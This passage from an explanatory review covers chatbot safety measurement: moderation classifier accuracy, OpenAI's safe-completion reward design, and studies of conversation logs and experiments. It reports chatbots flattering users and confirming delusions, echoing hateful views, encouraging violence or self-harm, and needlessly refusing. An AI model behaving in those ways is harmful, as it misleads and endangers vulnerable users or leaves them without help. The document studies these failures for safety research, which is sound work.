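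Waibl and colleagues dropped hate speech from the test of replies because most of the hate speech prompts were statements, and replies to them "tend to affirm the framing without contributing new harmful information". This echoing gave an output classifier little to detect. Excluding it made sense for a test of recognisably harmful text, but the scores above 95% for replies therefore don't cover the failure in which a chatbot agrees with a user's hateful statement.

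### Current results for images

Image moderation is much weaker. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) used five openly available generators, with the external safety filters off, to make pictures from ordinary news captions and harmful versions of those captions. Eight annotators rated 1,500 of the pictures, with at least four votes on each. The researchers compared these ratings with the results from ShieldGemma (Google's open classifier), OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon's Rekognition, counting a score above 0.5 as a flag. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in per cent.

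| Harm in the picture | ShieldGemma | OpenAI | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence or gore | 59.3 / 37.2 | 93.4 / 68.6 | 93.7 / 63.4 |
| Sexually explicit | 10.0 / 20.1 | 98.2 / 30.4 | 64.7 / 70.7 |
| Self-harm | 9.4 / 58.5 | 93.3 / 14.9 | 17.5 / 64.9 |
| Hate speech | 22.4 / 56.0 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 100.0 / 6.8 |
| Stereotypes | 9.9 / 31.7 | 5.2 / 8.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

ShieldGemma's recall of 37.2% is for violence and gore only, and means it missed more than three in five of the violent pictures. OpenAI's service was usually right when it flagged violence, sexual content or self-harm, but it missed most of the sexual content and nearly all of the self-harm, partly because of where the cut-off for flagging was set. The service would score a picture showing self-harm higher than one without it about 95% of the time, so a lower cut-off would find many more of the self-harm pictures, with some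 loss of precision.

All three systems ranked pictures for stereotypes no better than chance, so no cut-off would make them useful for detecting this harm. ShieldGemma and OpenAI have no category for stereotypes or hate speech in pictures, so the researchers used each system's highest score in any category it does have. The annotators also agreed less about these two harms (kappas of 0.62 and 0.61) than about violence (0.85). Whether a picture seems stereotyped depends heavily on the viewer, and all eight annotators were Greek.

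The generators sometimes produced harmful content that the prompts had not asked for. Prompts for gore led to sexual content in 7.6% of the pictures, and even the unaltered news captions led to stereotypes in 3.2%. Each figure is based on only 250 pictures.

### What a false alarm costs in a chat

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 80% and flags 1% of harmless exchanges. It catches 800 harmful exchanges, misses 200, and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

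$$\text{precision} = \frac{800}{800 + 9{,}990} \approx 7.4\%$$

For half the flags to be right, the classifier could flag no more than about 0.08% of harmless exchanges. A test with 300 harmless items is far too small to confirm a rate that low, which would take about 3,750 harmless items with no false alarms.

A social network with enough reviewers can tolerate a precision of 7.4%, because a flag can wait in a queue while the post stays up or stays hidden. In a chat, the user is waiting for an answer. If the service acts on every flag, it blocks or interrupts 10,790 replies, more than nine in ten of which are harmless replies to people who did nothing wrong.

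One remedy is to send only the flagged exchanges to a slower and better model. At the price Waibl and colleagues give for GPT-5.2, checking all 10,790 would cost about ten dollars and add roughly a second to each. If the better model confirmed 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 760 true flags and about 100 false ones would remain, for a precision of 88%. Real gains would be smaller, since the harmless exchanges that the first classifier wrongly flagged are probably harder than average to classify. The better model also can't recover the 200 harmful exchanges that the first one never flagged.

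### Rewarding a safe answer

A company can also change what the model writes, so that fewer replies need blocking. OpenAI used to train its models to decide from the prompt whether to answer or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call this brittle for dual-use requests, which may have a legitimate purpose but could also help someone do harm. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered one wording of a dual-use question but refused another that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI used safe-completion training, which judges the model's answer rather than the user's presumed intent.

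The training has two stages. First, the model reads the written policy for the relevant category, reasons about it and answers. OpenAI then filters out the unsafe answers and trains the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.

Safe-completion training teaches a model to respond in one of three ways. It answers harmless requests directly. If the subject is restricted but not wholly forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail, which is a safe-completion in the strict sense. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

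In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and receives a reward for each. One grader scores helpfulness, $h$, and another scores safety, $s$, both from 0 to 1 and both after reading the prompt as well as the reply. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The scores in this table are made up to show how the product works.

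| Reply to a dual-use request | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unsafe answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The full unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, and the bare refusal gets little. The safe overview gets more than either, as OpenAI wants, but the answer in the last row gets even more. OpenAI's stated aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores achieves that only if the safety grader marks minor violations down steeply enough.

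Adding the scores would create a different problem, because an unsafe answer would keep its points for helpfulness. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a sum of this kind to train a model that handles both text and images:

$$R = w_s R_{\text{safe}} + w_h R_{\text{help}} - w_o R_{\text{over}} + w_e R_{\text{eff}}$$

The four terms stand for a safe final answer, a helpful dialogue, a refusal of a harmless request (which lowers the score) and a dialogue with few clarifying questions, and each $w$ is a weight. The safety weight has to be much larger than the weight on needless refusal, because when the two were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. In OpenAI's product, a needless refusal has no separate penalty, and the model only misses the reward for helping.

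### Where OpenAI draws the line

To grade answers, OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illegal activity. Under the old version, the test was whether the user seemed to be seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the reply provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Graders look at step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and help with ideas. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods that car thieves use, but not targeted help with stealing a car. As with the Model Spec's rule on transforming text the user supplies, the judgment depends heavily on what the reply adds.

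Intent still matters to some extent under the policy. If a user openly says they want to hurt someone, the model should decline even when the information is general enough to give to anyone else. Whether an overview violates the policy can therefore depend on the conversation it appears in.

### What the safe-completion tests found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Each model gave four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and graded every reply.

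GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The controlled pair is better evidence about the training itself, and in that pair safety improved on dual-use prompts but stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. Some of GPT-5 Thinking's gain over o3 may therefore come from its being a stronger model.

Helpfulness rose too, by more than a full point on a scale from 1 to 4 for malicious prompts in the controlled pair. Some of that gain is almost automatic, because a bare refusal scores 1 and the new training teaches the model to add safety advice, which scores 2, and concrete alternatives, which score 3. The graders also scored helpfulness only for safe replies.

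The remaining failures were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also failed less often on these prompts. In the controlled pair, safety on the biology prompts was about the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

A study is weaker when its automated graders come from the company that trained the models, so OpenAI also paid outside reviewers to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. Three to five people judged each comparison without seeing OpenAI's policy or the names of the models. They rated 90% of the controlled safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more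 helpful in 30%. For GPT-5 Thinking and o3, the safety figures were 90% and 85%, and the helpfulness figures were 56% and 32%. These reviewers had no rubric that marked refusals down, so their preference is better evidence than the automated grades that the replies had become more useful.

In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one in one area, malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity, which fits their overall results. The likely cause is that a model that tries to be of some use to a person with a harmful aim has more chances to say too much than a model that stops after one sentence.

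### Later work on safe answers

The most direct follow-up, *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a general overview is less safe than OpenAI assumed. It uses 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same and only the apparent intent changes, from benign to dual-use to malicious. Four rewordings of each dual-use prompt bring the total to 805 prompts. It counts a model as safe on a set only if the model is safe on all three versions, because a model that handles obvious malice well and ambiguous requests badly could still have a good average. Small changes in wording often changed whether a model's answer to a dual-use prompt was safe.

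Uppaal and colleagues sorted the dual-use replies by type. Full answers to the original question were often unsafe. So were high-level answers to it, because an answer without steps can still point out weak spots or a useful strategy. Replies that first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. Requests for explanations and troubleshooting led to unsafe replies more often than requests for plans and procedures, where the danger is easier to see.

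Their measure of usefulness also multiplies safety by helpfulness. GPT-5.4 came first with 0.56 out of 1, and the average for 20 models was 0.42. A score near 1 is unlikely because there is often little safe help to give on a malicious prompt. GPT-5.4 also wrote the test prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tied for second, graded the answers, so the ranking is less reliable than the finding about types of reply.

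*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) steers a model towards offering safe alternatives without retraining it, by changing its internal activations while it writes. The method identifies one direction in those activations associated with refusing and another associated with explaining a refusal and suggesting something else. When the activations indicate that the model is inclined to refuse, the method pushes it towards refusal at the start of the reply and increasingly towards alternatives as the reply goes on. On two small open models, this produced more constructive replies to harmful requests and preserved performance on ordinary tasks.

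Kwon and colleagues also measure the "leakage rate", the share of suggested alternatives that are themselves unsafe. If 80% of replies offered an alternative and 5% of those alternatives were unsafe, 4% of all replies would contain an unsafe suggestion that a plain refusal would have avoided.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains the model's reasoning instead. It argues that safety-trained models tend either to avoid thinking about unsafe readings of a request and refuse by default, or to explore those readings and fail to return to a safe answer. Its method rewards a model for exploring unsafe readings and still giving a safe answer. A small model trained this way refused fewer harmless requests.

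### Agreement that the grading doesn't measure

Safe-completion grading checks for policy violations and facilitation, but doesn't separately measure whether a reply adopts the user's framing. The hate speech policy should catch some cases, since hate is one of the four harm categories in OpenAI's evaluation. But suppose the reply to the user who calls the neighbours vermin begins "You're right about them" and then gives a good letter about the noise. It helps with a lawful task and makes no harmful act easier, so it could well get full marks for safety. There is no obvious reason it would score lower for helpfulness either, and it might even score higher than a cooler reply.

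The finding about high-level answers suggests that framing matters for facilitation as well. Uppaal and colleagues say those answers are dangerous partly because they keep the prompt's risky frame, while the safer replies change it. But their grading counts only the resulting harm, so a reply that accepts a bad premise and gives away nothing dangerous would pass.

Child safety experts have described the damage such a reply could do. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists, psychologists and others who work with vulnerable young people. Each looked at two or three invented messages from a child, with two real chatbot replies to each message. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot helped with the gifts. Nothing in a list of gifts breaks a content rule, but the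 reply treated the relationship as normal. One practitioner called it "totally dismissive of the underlying concern", and another said it helped perpetuate a horrible situation.

The practitioners also saw replies whose danger depended entirely on the message they answered. In one case, a chatbot gave ordinary facts about local places to a young person who had just described a setback and might have been thinking of suicide. An output classifier would not flag those facts. Even an exchange classifier would have to detect the risk from hints, because the young person never stated it.

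### When a refusal does harm

Many safety tests count a refusal as a success, but the practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study saw it as a possible harm in itself. One said that a young person who has always heard that there is nobody to lean on, and finally asks for help and gets none, learns never to ask again. Another called it irresponsible to leave a child with a refusal and no way to get through the next few moments. So while most of the 9,990 false flags in the calculation above would be a nuisance, a few might affect someone who had nowhere else to turn.

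They preferred replies that showed some empathy, asked a question or two before giving advice, and directed the child to a trusted adult or a helpline. They didn't think a link alone was enough. One pointed out that a child who doesn't recognise a relationship as abusive won't call a number with "sexual assault" in its name. If the child had mentioned self-harm, a reply that gave only that number would satisfy Llama Guard's rule on self-harm but could still put the child off seeking help.

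The study can't show how often chatbots fail in these ways, because the researchers invented the messages, used single exchanges instead of long conversations, and chose pairs of replies for their differences. The practitioners also disagreed with each other. When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one practitioner endorsed the advice and another thought it could be very dangerous in that child's circumstances. Cha and colleagues suggest that chatbots ask for the missing context before giving advice, and that practitioners help decide which questions to ask.

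## What real conversation logs show

Conversation logs record what people typed and what the chatbot answered, so they can reveal failures that no test designer thought of. Because chats are private, researchers outside the companies have mostly had to use conversations that users chose to share. The companies can sample all their traffic, and they report far lower rates of harm than outside researchers do.

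### Who began it and what the chatbot did

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI friend or romantic partner. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected screenshots that users had posted on the app's main Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. After cleaning, they had 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, typically a few exchanges long, along with the posts that went with them. They found 10,314 instances of harmful behaviour by the chatbot. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10,371, or 29.3% of the excerpts.)

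About a third of the instances were harassment or violence, including sexual advances that continued after the user said no. In another quarter, Replika broke the unwritten rules of a relationship, for instance by dismissing the user's feelings or pressing them to stay. False information made up 18.7%. Some of the worst replies contain nothing harmful in themselves. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the user, Replika asks how the user might treat themselves tomorrow. The user answers "die", and Replika tells them to be mindful and enjoy the moment.

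Zhang and colleagues sorted the chatbot's part in these exchanges into four roles, based on whether the user or the AI began the harmful behaviour and whether the AI's involvement was direct or indirect. The AI was directly involved if it carried out or assisted the behaviour, and indirectly involved if it encouraged or allowed it.

| | Direct involvement | Indirect involvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI began it | **Perpetrator**: Replika tells a user, "You're a failure" | **Instigator**: Replika brings up drug use and says it has always thought it was cool |
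| The user began it | **Facilitator**: a user wants to drink too much, and Replika offers to help | **Enabler**: a user praises the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, and Replika says it loves him too |

An enabler often echoes the user, but a chatbot that merely fails to object also counts as one. The facilitator role is also wider than facilitation in OpenAI's sense, because it includes handing the user an imaginary joint in a role-play, which doesn't make any real act easier. The paper gives counts for each of 13 harmful behaviours but not for the roles, so we can't tell whether Replika more often started the harm or joined in.

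The grid works badly when the user opens a subject and the chatbot adds harm to it. In one role-play, the user wrote that they fell to the ground, and Replika responded by shooting them in the head. Zhang and colleagues call this perpetration, which is reasonable because falling over is harmless. In another, Replika walked in with beer and cocaine, the user wrote that they had overdosed and died, and Replika continued the scene. They call this instigation, although the user introduced the overdose.

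The note to the neighbours is even harder to label. The user was hostile first, which would make the chatbot a facilitator or an enabler, but the chatbot introduced the accusation of drug dealing, which would make it a perpetrator. A labeller who has to choose one role for the whole exchange must first decide which of these behaviours to count as the harmful one. Labellers would not have to make that choice if they recorded who supplied each harmful passage.

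Two researchers hand-coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts. On the batch they both labelled, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was above 0.67 for every category of harm. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on the 2,000 at a kappa of 0.66, then coded the other 33,390. The researchers found harm in 454 of their excerpts, or 22.7%, well below the 29.3% for the whole collection. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in a sample that size. GPT-4o probably flagged harm more readily than the researchers did, in which case the number of harmful excerpts by the researchers' standards would be closer to 8,000.

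The collection also over-represents strange and shocking conversations, because those are the screenshots people post. One popular challenge on the forum was to give Replika an imaginary gun or knife and see what it did. Nearly all of the six years came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the models were much weaker than today's.

### How closely companion chatbots follow a harmful message

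A role identifies who began the harm, but not how closely the chatbot followed. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this on more than 30,000 conversations that users had posted as screenshots on Reddit from January 2022 to December 2023. The conversations came from Replika, Character.AI (where people talk to invented characters) and similar apps. A vision model turned the screenshots into text with about 90% accuracy. The median conversation had five turns.

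The researchers used OpenAI's moderation service to score each turn for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. In 26.78% of conversations, something scored above 0.5. They then fitted a regression of roughly this form:

$$s_{\text{reply}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, s_{\text{message}} + u_d + \varepsilon$$

Here $s_{\text{message}}$ is the score of the user's message in one category, $s_{\text{reply}}$ is the score of the chatbot's next reply in the same category, $u_d$ is the conversation's baseline, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. If replies did not vary with the user's tone, $\beta_1$ would be zero. It was 0.209 for sexual content and 0.116 for harassment, which is a real but weak link. When a user's message scored 0.5 higher for sexual content, the reply scored about 0.10 higher on average. In a separate check, chatbots' replies also scored above their usual average immediately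 after a user's first message with a score over 0.5.

Chu and colleagues' counts give weaker support than they suggest for their conclusion that users overwhelmingly start the harmful talk. They recorded the turn on which a score first passed 0.5, separately for users and chatbots. Users had more of these first spikes on the first turn in all four categories, but over the first four turns combined, chatbots had more for violence (1,909 against 1,476) and harassment (2,339 against 1,947). Some of the chatbots' later spikes will be responses to users. But a screenshot usually starts in the middle of a chat, so the first turn it shows may already be a response to something earlier.

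Matching scores are also a poor measure of echoing. In one of the paper's examples, a user swears at a chatbot and the chatbot screams back. Both turns are hostile, so they would count towards mirroring, even though the chatbot is fighting with the user. In another, a user says they enjoy laughing at minorities and the chatbot replies, "I totally agree." This reply is purely an echo, and the moderation service has no category for echoing.

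The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 sort the replies to high-scoring messages into five types: playing along or flirting, scolding or retaliating, refusing politely or with a joke, saying "I don't know", and answering incoherently. Chatbots played along with about 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and refused fewer than 10% of these. For self-harm messages, they refused about 12% and answered about 27% incoherently.

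These shares are rough. When two people labelled 100 of the replies, GPT-4.1's labels were right only 61.3% of the time, and Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that is more reliable when categories are uneven in size, was 0.62. "Playing along" also covers very different things, from giving adults the erotic role-play they paid for to supporting a hateful opinion that a user was testing.

### Repeating an idea and making it bigger

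Five turns are too few to show a false idea growing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer records from 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, were psychologically harmed by their chatbot use. The researchers gathered the logs after press reports of deaths such as that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user. Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally.

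The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages, 31% of them from one person's log. Where the logs identify the model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accounts for 81% of the traffic and GPT-5 for 11.8%. The researchers drew up 28 codes, each for one thing a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot is conscious. A Gemini 3 model applied the codes to each message, using the three messages before it as context.

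Several codes cover sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. Moore and colleagues report markers of it in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, although a chart caption in the same paper says more than 70%. On average across users, 65% of chatbot messages praised or encouraged the user's view, 37.5% attached grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 36.3% restated what the user had said. Because a good listener also restates and encourages, the share of chatbot messages that endorsed a delusion, which averaged 29%, is a closer measure of harmful replies than the 80% figure.

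The chatbots often combined these habits. They rephrased what the user had said, approved of it, and then extrapolated by telling the user that the idea was unique and had large implications. In one log, a user brought up an earlier discussion about whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might keep it from being sentient. The chatbot offered to go deeper and added that this was "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

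This pattern is hard to detect because it combines echoing with unrequested elaboration. Much of each reply comes from the user, and the new part may be only a sentence of praise. If the user accepts that sentence and builds on it, the inflated idea appears in the next message as the user's own, and the chatbot can restate and enlarge it again. A classifier that compared each reply only with the latest message would record a series of small additions and miss how much the idea had grown over the conversation. The researchers' own annotator read four messages at a time, which isn't enough to trace where an idea began.

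In some of the 19 stories, it is hard to separate the user's contributions from the chatbot's. In one, the chatbot created a new framework of physics and the user developed it further. In another, the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, and the user built on the explanation and came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. A third user asked for a ritual text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it. Any system that attributes pasted text to the user would miss that the chatbot first wrote it.

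Both failures also followed romantic talk. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times the baseline. The odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the baseline, although expressing romantic interest is not a request for such a claim. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages at a similar point. The logs can't establish whether the flattery caused users' false beliefs or whether users who already held such beliefs prompted it. Testing whether flattery causes false beliefs requires experiments.

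### Replies to people who talked of violence or suicide

Moore and colleagues confirmed by hand 82 messages in which users said they wanted to hurt somebody. In a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and a chart, the chatbot then encouraged the violence. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he blamed for the death of his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

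The body of the paper gives 17% instead of a third. In the chart, 16.7% is the share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence, so the 17% is probably a mix-up. A more serious problem with the higher figure is that the researchers confirmed the users' messages by hand but relied on the Gemini model to classify most of the chatbots' replies. In a sample of ten replies that the model had marked as facilitating violence, human coders agreed with only three. That sample is very small, and false alarms may be less common right after a real threat, but the true rate could still be well below a third. Only two of the 19 users wrote more than four violent messages, so a few people may account for most of them.

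The chatbot responded better to suicidal thoughts, though still poorly. Across 69 messages expressing such thoughts, it acknowledged the person's feelings 66.2% of the time, discouraged self-harm or pointed to help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. That last label had the same three-in-ten record in the check.

Across all 28 codes, the Gemini model agreed with the majority of human coders (kappa 0.566) nearly as well as the coders agreed with each other (0.613). It rarely missed what they marked, but it flagged a lot that they didn't. The coders confirmed four of the 13 messages it flagged for grand significance, so the 37.5% above is probably too high as well.

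### Samples of ordinary use

Everyone in Moore and colleagues' sample had reported harm or had family who reported it, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Measuring how common such conversations are requires sampling ordinary use, which so far mostly the companies themselves have done.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person ends up with inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what somebody values, so they mainly rated each conversation's *potential* to cause this, from none to severe.

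For beliefs, they call this reality distortion potential. It is mild if the AI lets a small factual error pass, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Because the severe category combines confirmed delusions with fabricated information, this rate doesn't show how common each one is.

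The researchers also used summaries of groups of similar conversations to study how the distortion came about. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, followed by false precision, meaning specific claims about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was less common. In one group of conversations, Claude answered users' suspicions of surveillance with "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, while the suspicions grew to include relatives, colleagues and intelligence services. The users often came back for more validation and built on each answer. This is the best evidence so far that, at least where false beliefs are concerned, assistants in ordinary use echo users more often than they invent claims.

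Signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. The researchers looked for such signs in moderate cases too, so this figure isn't a subset of the 0.076%. It is probably an undercount, since people who act on bad advice don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

The study also found a form of co-authorship that hardly any harm taxonomy covers. Some users had Claude write whole romantic messages, with emojis and instructions about when to send them, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. They sent each message with few or no changes and returned for the next one. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those messages would not break a content rule, and any harm came from another person receiving them as the user's own words.

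Claude Opus 4.5 produced the ratings, and more than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that humans had rated none, mild or moderate. A smaller model first screened the conversations and kept almost 90% of those with any moderate or severe rating. It also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study provides little evidence about facilitation.

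In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how many users seem to be in trouble. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people. The shares of messages were lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicidal thoughts (including implicit signs) and 0.03% for attachment.

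OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80% in recent traffic, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so the estimate doesn't show how common such replies are. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compliance with those standards rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the results don't represent ordinary traffic. Clinicians who judged replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71–77% of the time; random guesses would agree half the time.

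### Simulated users who are already at risk

Outside researchers who can't sample a company's traffic can still create conversations with its product. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had a language model play nine invented users of Replika. The personas had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the incel community, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist chose the descriptions. Each persona first chatted with Replika about everyday life to give the account some history, then worked through scenarios that raised a particular risk. A second model checked each message and had it rewritten if it sounded out of character.

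The 25 scenarios and the earlier small talk produced 1,674 exchanges. GPT-5 labelled 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful and 90.9% as supportive or mirroring. Supportive replies were usually fine, but 71.8% were harmful when a persona stated an intention to do something risky. One persona felt guilty about eating and planned to go without food the next day. Replika replied with a sentence that would be kind in almost any other conversation: "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." Of the 79 replies that changed the subject or set a limit, only one was harmful.

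Rates of harmful replies varied widely between scenarios. Replika gave harmful replies 43.8–62.5% of the time in eating disorder scenarios and 46.9% of the time when a depressed persona was withdrawing from other people, but none when a persona expressed active thoughts of suicide. In the older Reddit screenshots, Replika had sometimes responded enthusiastically to such thoughts. The developers appear to have dealt with the best-known danger but not with less familiar ones, though each eating disorder and depression rate is based on only about 30 replies. Character.AI did worse overall, with harmful replies in 35.7% of 1,586 exchanges.

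The labels agreed with human judgement on harm in 86.8% of 250 exchanges. If about 15% of replies are harmful, that is only slightly better than the 85% or so that a labeller would score by calling every reply harmless. The same GPT-5 classifier decided both whether a reply was supportive and whether it was harmful, so any bias it had could have strengthened the link between the two.

### Why the rates differ so much

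The table gives one headline rate from each study.

| Study | Sample | What the rate counts | Rate | Agreement on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Replika excerpts posted on Reddit, 2017–2023 | Excerpts with harmful behaviour by the chatbot | 29.3% | Kappa 0.66, model against humans |
| Chu and colleagues | Companion chats posted on Reddit, 2022–2023 | Conversations with a harm score above 0.5 | 26.78% | AC1 0.62, for reply types only |
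| Moore and colleagues | 19 users who reported harm, mostly GPT-4o | Chatbot messages endorsing a delusion, averaged over users | 29% | Kappa 0.566, model against humans |
| Juneja and Lomidze | Simulated at-risk users of Replika, published May 2026 | Harmful replies | 15.2% | 86.8% accuracy |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations, December 2025 | Conversations with severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | Over 95% within one level |
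| OpenAI | ChatGPT traffic, October 2025 | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 71–77% between clinicians, for replies only |

A single study can produce much of a several-hundredfold gap, depending on what it counts and in which conversations. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the 0.076% covers severe reality distortion in all kinds of conversation. If you also count moderate cases, include value judgements and actions, and look only at conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate is about 8%, or 100 times higher. About 40% of Claude conversations were about software, where the same broader measure stayed below 1%. Companion apps have little such traffic to lower their average.

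Posting habits could account for most of the rest. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful exchanges, $q$ the share among those that people post, and $k$ the number of times likelier a user is to post a harmful exchange than a harmless one. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = k \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $q$ at 29.3%, $k$ would have to be about 3.7 if the true rate were 10%, and about 41 if it were 1%. Either value of $k$ seems possible on a forum where people post screenshots to amuse each other. The Reddit collections are good for finding kinds of failure, but because nobody has measured $k$, they are nearly useless for estimating how often those failures happen.

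The persona test instead measures the chance of a bad reply given that the user is at risk. Suppose a chatbot mishandled half of all messages with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI estimates that those are 0.01% of messages, so the chatbot would fail on one message in 20,000. It would look very safe on average but be dangerous for the people who most needed it to be careful. A company needs the overall rate to decide how many reviewers to hire, and the conditional rate to judge whether the chatbot can be trusted with someone in a crisis.

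False alarms make the low rates uncertain too. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. Missed cases would make the measured rate too low. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its figures significantly.

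## Experiments and models on agreement, co-writing and delegation

Unlike conversation logs, experiments can show whether a chatbot's flattery changes what people believe, because researchers randomly assign participants to different kinds of reply. Several teams have run such experiments on advice, writing and delegated tasks. Trying to induce a delusion would be unethical, so one team used a mathematical model to study delusions instead.

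### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on advice about personal disputes, with 1,604 participants. The version in *Science* (2026) adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. All the participants lived in the United States, and their average age was 38.

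Two of the experiments used disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose cases in which the forum had blamed the person asking but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined being that person and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right. In the other experiment, participants recalled one of their own real disputes and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot modified either to affirm or to disapprove. The affirming version took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do.

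The table gives the average rating of people who got affirming replies minus that of people who got disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dispute, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Invented dispute, with a reply credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

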